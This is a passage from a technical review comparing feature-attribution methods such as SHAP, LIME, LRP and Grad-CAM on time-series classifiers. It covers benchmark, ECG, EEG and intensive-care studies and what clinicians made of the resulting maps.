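Integrated gradients was best on the remaining two datasets. Explanation power is a relative score, so a lead of 0.4 can correspond to a tiny difference in accuracy. The scores also depend on both the method and the classifier it explains, since the GradientSHAP row depends on how well the ResNet learned each task.

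Even on the same classifier, the gap between SHAP and LIME may be partly due to software. The SHAP maps came from the timeXplain library, which runs Kernel SHAP on slices of the series, while the LIME maps came from the original LIME code, which probably treated each time step as a separate feature.

A committee was clearly useful on recordings of people jumping. Domain experts had marked the part of the signal that distinguishes good jumps from bad ones, and the SHAP and LIME maps of MrSEQL highlighted it. However, a ResNet with 92% accuracy, used alone to evaluate the maps, ranked the random map first. The full committee corrected this. A deletion test on a single accurate network, the test most studies here report, can therefore rank even a random map above informative ones.

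#### SHAP against dCAM

Serramazza and colleagues compared SHAP maps of ROCKET with dCAM's channel-by-channel maps of a ResNet. Two of the datasets were real, one with three channels of acceleration from jumps and the other with eight channels of joint heights from a strength exercise. They ranked the maps with AMEE after joining all the channels into one long series.

| Dataset | Map | Explanation power | Time to compute the maps |
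|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | SHAP | 1.00 | 7.15 hours |
| Jumps | Random | 0.99 | – |
| Jumps | dCAM | 0.39 | 30 seconds |
| Strength exercise | SHAP | 1.00 | 24 hours |
| Strength exercise | dCAM | 0.33 | 15 minutes |
| Strength exercise | Random | 0.07 | – |

SHAP took 96 times as long as dCAM on the strength exercise and 858 times as long on the jumps, where dCAM has only six possible orders of the three channels to process. SHAP averaged about 144 seconds per recording over the test sets of 179 and 601 recordings. The gap is partly due to hardware, since dCAM ran on a graphics processor and SHAP did not.

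On the jump data, SHAP was barely better than random numbers, which Serramazza and colleagues suspect is due to the long quiet stretches after each jump. On the strength exercise data, SHAP beat random numbers by a wide margin. There, dCAM ranked the hips as the most important joints, while SHAP and experts ranked them last. But the two methods explained different classifiers, and the ResNet that dCAM explained, which had 79% accuracy, may have relied on the hips.

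The same study includes three artificial datasets, in which the evidence fills 10 of 100 time steps in 10 of 20 channels. When SHAP explained a separate classifier for each channel, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.99, 0.91 and 0.49 on the three datasets, against 0.63, 0.35 and 0.06 for dCAM. Random maps scored 0.05. The researchers had set the SHAP segments to fit the window of planted evidence exactly, which a user with real data couldn't do.

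A more serious problem is that a plain linear classifier, which ignores the order of time steps, reached 100% accuracy on all three datasets. The generator creates the difference between classes by adding or subtracting a constant, so a weighted sum of the values is enough to separate them. Serramazza and colleagues advise against using these datasets to evaluate explanations of time series. XTSC-Bench and the artificial part of the AMEE study use the same generator.

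### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly include the older methods as baselines for a method of their own. *TimeSliver* (2026) proposes a classifier that explains itself and compares it with Grad-CAM, LIME, Kernel SHAP and GradientSHAP, among others. One of its tests measures how much the logit changes after the removal of 2% or 5% of the time points, and higher is better. The discussion reads an increase as a sign that the removed points counted against the class. The averages for 2%, with standard deviations, are:

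| Method | EEG | Audio | FordA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.04 ± 0.11 | −0.07 ± 0.23 | −0.03 ± 0.18 |
| LIME | 0.05 ± 0.10 | −0.10 ± 0.20 | −0.08 ± 0.21 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.06 ± 0.11 | −0.17 ± 0.35 | −0.04 ± 0.18 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.00 ± 0.17 | −0.22 ± 0.30 | −0.05 ± 0.17 |
| Random | −0.11 ± 0.20 | −0.25 ± 0.27 | −0.04 ± 0.17 |

On FordA, no method in the table differs from random removal by more than 0.04. On the brain recordings, Grad-CAM, LIME and Kernel SHAP all beat the random control but are within 0.02 of one another, so this test can't rank them. It is also an odd test for Grad-CAM, whose usual form sets evidence against the class to zero.

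*Explainable Fall Detection for Elderly Monitoring via Temporally Stable SHAP* (2026) does find a difference. Its network detects falls from body-skeleton recordings, and the test removes pairs of one joint and one moment in order of relevance. Removing pairs in the order given by SHAP, or by a version of it smoothed over time, reduced the network's confidence more than using Grad-CAM's order. If the network mixes the joints early, Grad-CAM can't tell them apart, and it would be fairer to remove all joints together at each moment, as with ECG leads. All three methods ran in under 100 milliseconds, so SHAP isn't always slow.

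The ranking changes again on sequences that are not signals. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (2026) tests networks that recommend films and short videos from a user's history. It measures faithfulness as a correlation, where −1 is best. GradientSHAP and Deep SHAP scored below −0.8 on both versions of the video data. Grad-SAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that combines attention weights with their gradients, scored below −0.9 on two recommenders but only −0.308 on a plain transformer with long histories. The paper links this weaker score to attention weights becoming nearly uniform over long sequences. Long recordings may cause the same problem for gradient-weighted attention maps of signals.

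*SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) computes Shapley values over segments of a recording that match shapelets, which are short typical patterns learned from the training data. The method had the best average result on 112 UCR datasets in a deletion test that removed the least relevant steps first. The main experiments compare it with integrated gradients and newer masking methods, so they don't show how it compares with ordinary SHAP, LIME, LRP or Grad-CAM.

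Replacing SHAPEX's learned segments with equal-length ones made it perform worse on the two datasets where Huang and colleagues tried this. Papadeas and colleagues mostly found equal-length segments good enough, but the other segmentation methods they tried ignore class labels. SHAPEX uses them to learn its shapelets, which could account for the difference.

### Recurring findings and the settings behind them

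Several of these studies use the same data. FordA appears in the 2019 comparison, Löffler and colleagues, Turbé and colleagues, and *TimeSliver*, and three other studies use the generator whose task a linear classifier can solve. A finding that recurs across them may partly reflect the shared data.

| Finding | Evidence | Setting that could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| LIME is close to random | 2019 comparison; LIME on ROCKET in AMEE; FordA in *TimeSliver* | Single steps as units, a cap on nonzero scores, too few copies |
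| LIME is less faithful than its rivals even with segments | Höllig and colleagues | One score for the whole segment, tested on individual values |
| Kernel SHAP is close to random | Turbé and colleagues; FordA in *TimeSliver* | Far more values than model runs |
| SHAP on segments beats LIME | AMEE | Segments for SHAP, probably single steps for LIME |
| LRP is strong on convolutional networks | 2019 comparison | Unknown, since the paper names no rule |
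| LRP changes little when the weights are random | Löffler and colleagues | The same near-basic rule in every layer |
| Grad-CAM's rank changes with the test | Löffler and colleagues; the fall-detection study | Size of the deleted unit, channels deleted separately |

The evidence for SHAP is the most consistent, provided that its estimator is given enough runs or few enough units. SHAP comes first or close to first across very different classifiers in the 2019 comparison, in Turbé and colleagues, in AMEE and against dCAM. These tests somewhat favour both SHAP and occlusion, because both methods work by hiding parts of the signal.

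*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026), which uses attribution maps to shorten training data, still describes SHAP's computation time as vast. It pairs SHAP with a simpler method that hides one segment at a time.

A small experiment could settle part of the question about default settings. Turbé and colleagues published their code, data and trained networks, so a researcher could rerun Kernel SHAP on their artificial series with ten segments per channel and 5,000 copies. Kernel SHAP would then rate 60 segments instead of 3,000 values, with about 83 runs for each. A score well above the random control's 0.407 on the transformer would show that the original result came from the settings, not the method.

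## Results on heart, brain and hospital data

Medical signals often have more detailed expert labels than general benchmark data. In some ECG collections every heartbeat has its own label, so researchers can check whether an attribution map highlights the abnormal one. With simulated brain signals, they can also choose where the evidence lies.

### Abnormal heartbeats in a single lead

In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022) compared eleven methods, including Grad-CAM, LIME, LRP and two versions of SHAP. They used Icentia11K, a public collection of single-lead ECG recordings from 11,000 patients. Each example had 2,049 time steps, or about eight seconds. An 18-layer one-dimensional ResNet classified each example as having only normal beats, at least one premature atrial contraction, or at least one premature ventricular contraction.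 These contractions are early heartbeats triggered in the upper and lower heart chambers, respectively. The network's accuracy was 90%.

Suh and colleagues scored only abnormal examples that the network had classified correctly with a probability above 90%. That left about 3,272 examples per run, and they averaged five runs. They used three tests:

- The localisation score takes the n highest-scoring time steps, where n is the number of steps in the abnormal beats. It divides the overlap between the two sets by their union.
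- The pointing game counts how often the single highest-scoring step lies in an abnormal beat.
- The degradation score comes from a deletion test in both orders, which replaces windows of 16 steps with their own average.

| Method | Localisation | Pointing game | Degradation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.485 | 0.705 | 0.888 | 0.692 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.224 | 0.684 | 0.885 | 0.598 |
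| Gradient × input | 0.218 | 0.574 | 0.875 | 0.555 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.213 | 0.556 | 0.883 | 0.551 |
| LIME | 0.121 | 0.340 | 0.423 | 0.295 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.116 | 0.398 | 0.237 | 0.250 |
| LRP | 0.138 | 0.225 | 0.384 | 0.249 |
| Random | 0.109 | 0.186 | 0.004 | 0.099 |

The averages in the table are calculated from its three columns, because the averages Suh and colleagues report for LIME (0.250), integrated gradients (0.583) and the random map (0.009) don't match their own columns. With the corrected averages, LIME moves ahead of Kernel SHAP, and Grad-CAM's lead over integrated gradients falls from the reported 18% to 16%.

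Suh and colleagues don't state which LRP rule they used, how many altered copies they used for LIME and Kernel SHAP, or whether these two methods hid single time steps or segments. They ran everything in the Captum library. If they kept its defaults, which may also have held back Kernel SHAP in the tests by Turbé and colleagues, each LIME or Kernel SHAP map had only 25 equations for 2,049 unknown scores. Both methods still did clearly better than random in the pointing game and the degradation test, so their maps contained some information. But their low ranks are weak evidence of how they would do with 20 segments and 500 runs.

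### Planted events in simulated brain signals

A year later, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, got a very different ranking. They tested twelve methods, including Grad-CAM, LRP and DeepLIFT but not LIME or SHAP.

Each simulated recording lasted one second, with 250 time steps at 62 electrodes. The software placed a signal source inside a model of the head, calculated what each electrode would measure, and added noise at five levels. Separate networks learned three tasks:

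| Task | What differed between the classes | Classes | Accuracy with least noise | Accuracy with most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Time, sign or source of a peak 50 or 100 milliseconds wide | 4 | 99.5% | 73.7% |
| Frequency | Frequency band of a burst lasting 400 to 600 milliseconds | 4 | 98.0% | 42.0% |
| Scalp location | Source in the left or right half of the brain | 2 | 99.0% | 71.7% |

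For timing and frequency, the score was the share of a map's relevance that fell on the planted event. In both tasks, DeepLIFT came first, closely followed by LRP and gradient times input, and Grad-CAM was near the bottom. For scalp location, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal instead measured the cosine similarity between the map and the true pattern across the electrodes, because the head spreads every signal to all of them. Grad-CAM and its variant Score-CAM scored highest on this measure, and LRP was good but lower. Grad-CAM's score fell faster than the others' at the highest noise levels.

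They recommend DeepLIFT or LRP for general use, and Grad-CAM for scalp location when the network classifies well. The Grad-CAM recommendation doesn't apply to the many EEG networks that mix the electrodes in an early layer.

### Why Grad-CAM wins on heartbeats and loses on short events

The two studies most likely conflict because Grad-CAM's maps are wide and the studies score width differently. This is an inference that neither study tested, but simple arithmetic and the published scores allow a partial check.

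Suh and colleagues count every step of an abnormal beat as correct, from the midpoint between its main spike and the previous one to the midpoint between its main spike and the next. Suppose this beat covers 200 steps and the network relies only on a spike of 30 steps. A map that ranks exactly those 30 steps first, with random low scores everywhere else, gets a localisation score of about 0.12. A map with a smooth hill 200 steps wide gets 0.60 even if the hill's centre is 50 steps from the beat's centre, although this map describes the network less well.

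The table above mostly fits this explanation. Grad-CAM has more than twice the localisation score of integrated gradients, but only a small lead in the pointing game, where width doesn't matter. Their degradation scores are almost equal. Localisation accounts for over 90% of Grad-CAM's lead in the average. Deep SHAP also matches Grad-CAM in the degradation test but trails it by 0.15 in the pointing game, so width can't explain all the differences.

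In the simulated EEGs, the events in the timing task were about 13 or 25 steps long. Based on the layers that Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal describe, each position in the last layer with a time filter covers about 140 of the 250 steps, and neighbouring positions are 16 steps apart. A short event can activate every position whose window contains it. If the relevance were spread evenly over 140 steps, a 13-step event would contain 9% of it and a 25-step event 18%.

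The frequency task is a useful check because its bursts covered 100 to 150 steps, so a wide map should lose much less there. Most methods scored high on this task, but Grad-CAM was still among the four worst, probably because of the scoring. A method gets full marks if all its relevance lies inside the burst, even if it highlights only a few steps, so a wide map gains nothing by filling the event. The localisation score of Suh and colleagues does reward filling it, so the ranking depends on the score as well as on the length of the event.

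Frick, Glüge and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Medical Time Series Data*, complicate this explanation. They planted square waves in artificial signals and also measured the share of relevance inside the planted region. Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++, which weights the feature maps using higher-order derivatives, beat LRP with the epsilon rule on all three datasets with noise. They also marked more of the planted region. If each pooling layer in this network halved the resolution, as is usual, its last convolutional layer had a position every four steps, compared with every 16 in the EEG network. Finer maps would lose less relevance outside the event. Frick and colleagues, however, attribute LRP's result to its multiplication by the input.

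A fourth dataset reversed the pattern, with the signal dropping from a constant background to zero in the planted region. Every method whose map multiplies by the input then failed, as did Grad-CAM++ and occlusion with zeros. Frick and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM++'s failure to a stretch of zeros producing zeros in every later layer, which happens only if the filters have no biases. In the small gap example with a bias of +1, Grad-CAM found the flat stretch. The planted peaks in the simulated EEGs stood out from a baseline of zero, which suits LRP and DeepLIFT with a zero reference. Their good ranks there don't carry over to flat or low-amplitude evidence, where LRP with the epsilon rule did badly in the 2026 ECG study by Gumpfer and colleagues.

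Suh and colleagues published their code and used public data, so the width explanation would be easy to test directly. A researcher could count only the main spike of each abnormal beat as correct and recalculate the localisation scores. If Grad-CAM still scored highest, width would not explain its lead. Premature atrial contractions would need extra care, because part of the evidence for them is the short gap before the beat, and half of that gap belongs to the previous, normal beat.

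### Deleting what Grad-CAM highlights

In the 2022 study, Grad-CAM also had the highest degradation score, which doesn't depend on labelled beats. A much larger study from March 2026, *Signal or noise?* by Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, was less favourable to Grad-CAM. It used 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients of a hospital in Utrecht, and reduced each recording to one typical heartbeat in eight leads. The researchers trained ten convolutional networks for each of nine diagnoses, such as atrial fibrillation. The average area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was above 0.95 for every diagnosis.

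The study compared twelve methods, including Grad-CAM and three versions of SHAP, but not LRP, LIME or Kernel SHAP. The deletion test replaced the 1% of values with the highest absolute relevance and repeated this 30 times. The replacement values came from a straight line between neighbouring values, with a little noise added.

| Values deleted in order of | AUROC after 30% of the input |
|---|---|
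| SmoothGrad | About 0.50 |
| Deep SHAP, gradient × input, gradient | About 0.65 |
| Most other methods | About 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

Deleting what Grad-CAM highlighted barely reduced the networks' performance. This may be because the network mixed eight leads in its first layer, so Grad-CAM could not pick out the important one, whereas the earlier study by Suh and colleagues used a single lead. The size of the deleted unit also differed, but for that to explain the result, Grad-CAM would have to do better with stretches than with single values, and Löffler and colleagues found the opposite.

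The treatment of negative scores may matter most. Captum, which both studies used, leaves out Grad-CAM's ReLU step by default, so its maps can contain negative values. Suh and colleagues tried both raw and absolute scores, and Grad-CAM did better with raw ones. Arends and colleagues ranked by absolute value. If they kept the default, their test also deleted evidence against the diagnosis, which can raise the network's output instead of lowering it. Repeating the test with only positive scores would show whether this affected their result.

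The results don't include a random map for comparison, which also makes SmoothGrad's deletion result, the best in the table, harder to interpret. SmoothGrad may give high scores to many isolated values. Adding noise to these would make the whole trace jagged, which can confuse a network wherever the evidence is. SmoothGrad's maps also kept some similarity to the originals when Arends and colleagues randomised the network's weights, so they are partly independent of what the network learned.

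The researchers also compared maps of the same ECG from networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65 for most methods, and Grad-CAM's correlation varied the most. Two equally accurate networks can rely on different parts of a heartbeat, so a low correlation doesn't prove that a map is wrong, but it does make a map from one network weak evidence about the disease. A researcher looking for new signs of a disease would need maps from several networks.

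### LRP's conflicting results

LRP had the lowest average score of any method in the ECG study by Suh and colleagues, but it was close to the top in the simulated EEGs. With a very small ε, LRP gives the same map as gradient times input on a ReLU network, and Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal found the two very similar. In the ECG study, however, gradient times input scored 0.555 and LRP 0.249, so Suh and colleagues used a different rule or a larger ε, or there was a software error.

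Two details make a software problem plausible. First, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation have identical scores to four decimal places in all three tests. Guided backpropagation should give different maps because it drops negative gradients at every ReLU, so this adjustment probably had no effect. Second, the network was a ResNet, in which shortcut connections add the output of earlier layers to that of later ones. Captum's LRP requires the user to replace each of these additions with a special module. Otherwise, the relevance is copied to both branches instead of divided between them. An 18-layer ResNet has eight such additions, while the EEG network had no shortcuts. If this is the cause, the low score is not evidence against LRP as a method, but others who run it on a ResNet could have the same problem.

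The results of the randomisation checks also conflict. Löffler and colleagues found that LRP often gave similar maps before and after they randomised the model's weights. On simulated EEGs, LRP, DeepLIFT, gradient times input and Grad-CAM passed two checks, one that randomised the weights and one that randomised the training labels. Grad-CAM++, which Frick and colleagues ranked best, failed both.

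Both studies used the epsilon rule, so a difference in LRP rules doesn't explain this. Löffler and colleagues used a tiny ε. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal don't give a value, but their LRP results are similar to gradient times input, which implies a small one.

How the maps are compared could matter more. Suppose relevance is amplitude times some factor, both vary randomly around zero, and randomising the network replaces the factor with an unrelated one. The correlation between the two maps is then zero on average if they keep their signs, but about 0.39 if the comparison uses their absolute values, because high-amplitude points tend to get large values in both maps. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal counted a correlation above 0.3 as a warning sign, so the same maps could pass or fail depending on whether the signs are kept. They took the absolute value of the correlation, but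 don't mention taking absolute values of the maps.

This is only a possible explanation, because integrated gradients also multiplies by the input, yet it passed the test in the study by Löffler and colleagues. In a third study, by Arends and colleagues, the correlation for gradient times input on a network for atrial fibrillation fell to nearly zero after randomisation. Gradient times input is equivalent to basic LRP on such networks, so two of the three studies suggest that basic LRP depends on the weights.

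### Patient records and intensive care

Unlike an ECG, hospital data often have no waveform for a doctor to inspect. A patient's record might contain laboratory values and diagnosis codes recorded at irregular intervals over several visits.

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods on records from MIMIC-IV, a public hospital database. Their networks predicted death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each task they trained a recurrent network, a transformer and a recurrent network with an added attention layer, which gave nine pairs of network and task, six of them with attention.

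A map's score depends on how far the predicted probability falls after removing the inputs that the method ranks as relevant (comprehensiveness) and after removing those it ranks as irrelevant (sufficiency). The score is comprehensiveness multiplied by one minus sufficiency, so a method with a comprehensiveness of 0.4 and a sufficiency of 0.1 scores 0.36. The table gives the number of pairs in which one method beat another.

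| Method | Against random | Against LIME | Against Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 | – |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | – | 2 of 9 |

Kernel SHAP was reliable but not the best, and LIME, with 200 altered copies per patient, lost to random scores in a third of the pairs. Gradient-weighted attention, which weights attention maps by their gradients much as Grad-CAM weights feature maps, ranked first, but it beat integrated gradients in only four of six pairs. Fan and colleagues note one exception to its good results, a transformer that had barely learned its task. Its accuracy on length of stay was 24%, against 58% to 59% for the other two networks. DeepLIFT lost to random scores three times, always on networks with attention.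 These win counts treat narrow and large wins the same.

Fan and colleagues call Kernel SHAP and LIME computationally infeasible for these tasks. Explaining all 137,778 patients in the mortality task would take an estimated 300 hours with Kernel SHAP and 64 hours with LIME, or about 7.8 and 1.7 seconds per patient. A hospital that only wants maps for 500 flagged patients a day would need about 65 minutes with Kernel SHAP, which is slow but feasible. The stronger argument against Kernel SHAP is that integrated gradients was faster than both methods and gave better maps.

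#### A new prediction every five minutes

Some intensive-care models update their prediction throughout a patient's stay, which raises problems that a single prediction doesn't. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) studies a transformer that predicts whether a patient's circulation will fail in the next 12 hours. A seven-day stay has 2,016 time steps of 231 variables, or 465,696 values.

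Methods such as GradientSHAP and Deep SHAP produce one map of all these values for every prediction. With 2,016 predictions and two classes, one patient has about 1.9 billion scores, and there is no agreed way to combine them. Averaging over time would hide when a warning sign first mattered. Yadav and Subbian compared maps at two neighbouring time steps for each of two patients and found that they changed a lot within five minutes. GradientSHAP and Deep SHAP also gave most of the relevance to the current time step and almost none to earlier ones.

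These may not be faults of the methods. A patient's latest blood pressure may be the best predictor, in which case a map that highlights it is right. Yadav and Subbian also chose time steps during a failure, although the model's task is to predict failure in patients who aren't already in failure. The network probably had no training labels for such moments, so its outputs there, and any maps of them, may be erratic. A fairer test would use the hours before the failure and check whether the predictions also jump between neighbouring steps.

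They also report that methods that hide or shuffle values assigned relevance to measurements taken after the prediction. Their network's attention covers only the past, so hiding later values should not affect that prediction. The software more likely explained several predictions together than the network used information from the future.

Yadav and Subbian prefer methods that learn a mask over the input, such as DynaMask and ExtremalMask, because their maps were smoother and became brighter before a failure. But DynaMask's training rewards smooth masks, so smoothness is no evidence that its maps are faithful. The study used no deletion test and did not include LIME or Kernel SHAP. With half a million values per patient, both would need to group the values into coarse units. Even if each unit covered one variable over six hours, there would be 6,468 units per patient (231 variables × 28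 six-hour windows).

### What clinicians made of the maps

Grad-CAM is the most widely used attribution method in ECG research, but few researchers have asked doctors whether the maps help. Storås, Andersen and colleagues did so in *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* (2023), using a network that predicts a patient's sex from an ECG with 74% accuracy on test data. Two physicians looked at Grad-CAM maps, including those for the 15 normal ECGs that the network classified with the most certainty.

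Neither could link the highlighted areas to a consistent feature of the waves. They expected the network to mark the same part of every heartbeat, and most of the maps didn't. Their confidence in the network fell after they saw the maps. They also asked for the predicted probabilities and information about the data, which the maps don't provide.

About 93% of the maps for women were almost entirely dark, compared with 60% for men. The physicians suspected that the network had learned patterns typical of men and classified everyone else as female. That would explain the dark maps, since Grad-CAM has nothing to highlight when a pattern is missing. The maps may have been accurate but still useless to the physicians. Doctors also can't tell a patient's sex from an ECG, so they had no known sign to look for. The result might be different for a disease with a well-known sign.

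In *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification* (2024), Riek, Gokhale and colleagues asked clinicians to rate saliency maps from networks that look for heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, using ECGs recorded before patients reached hospital. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average rating was 0.96 for clinical relevance and 0.66 for helpfulness, with a wide spread. Confidence in the predictions was higher, at 1.71. The maps often emphasised two particular leads even when the typical changes were obvious in others. Riek and colleagues suspect that the layers that combine the 12 leads cause this, which fits the problem that mixing leads causes for Grad-CAM.

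Storås, Mæland and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps*, had medical experts judge nine methods, including Grad-CAM and GradientSHAP, on a network that measures intervals and amplitudes in ECGs. The experts' judgments disagreed considerably with the results of a test that alters the input. This isn't surprising, since the experts judged plausibility and the test was meant to measure faithfulness. The best method depended on which measurement the network predicted, and Storås and colleagues recommend trying several.

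The most encouraging result comes from the sleep study by Kraft and colleagues, which measured performance as well as opinions. Eight professional scorers marked arousals in overnight recordings without help, with the network's predictions alone, or with predictions plus explanations. They received help either from the start or only as a check after they had finished. As a final check, predictions with explanations improved the scorers' accuracy on individual arousals by a median of about 30% compared with predictions alone, but also took more time. Most scorers preferred help from the start, and seven of the eight would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

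This improvement can't be credited to the attribution maps alone. The explanations combined DeepLIFT maps with the network's confidence scores and decision threshold, and scorers can use confidence scores alone to decide which events to check again. Kraft and colleagues also simplified the maps, showing only positive relevance above a threshold for the ten most important channels in a 60-second window. Accuracy was measured against the same clinical standard that the network had learned from, so scorers who followed the network more closely would automatically score better. Adding a group that saw the confidence scores without the maps would show how much the maps contributed.
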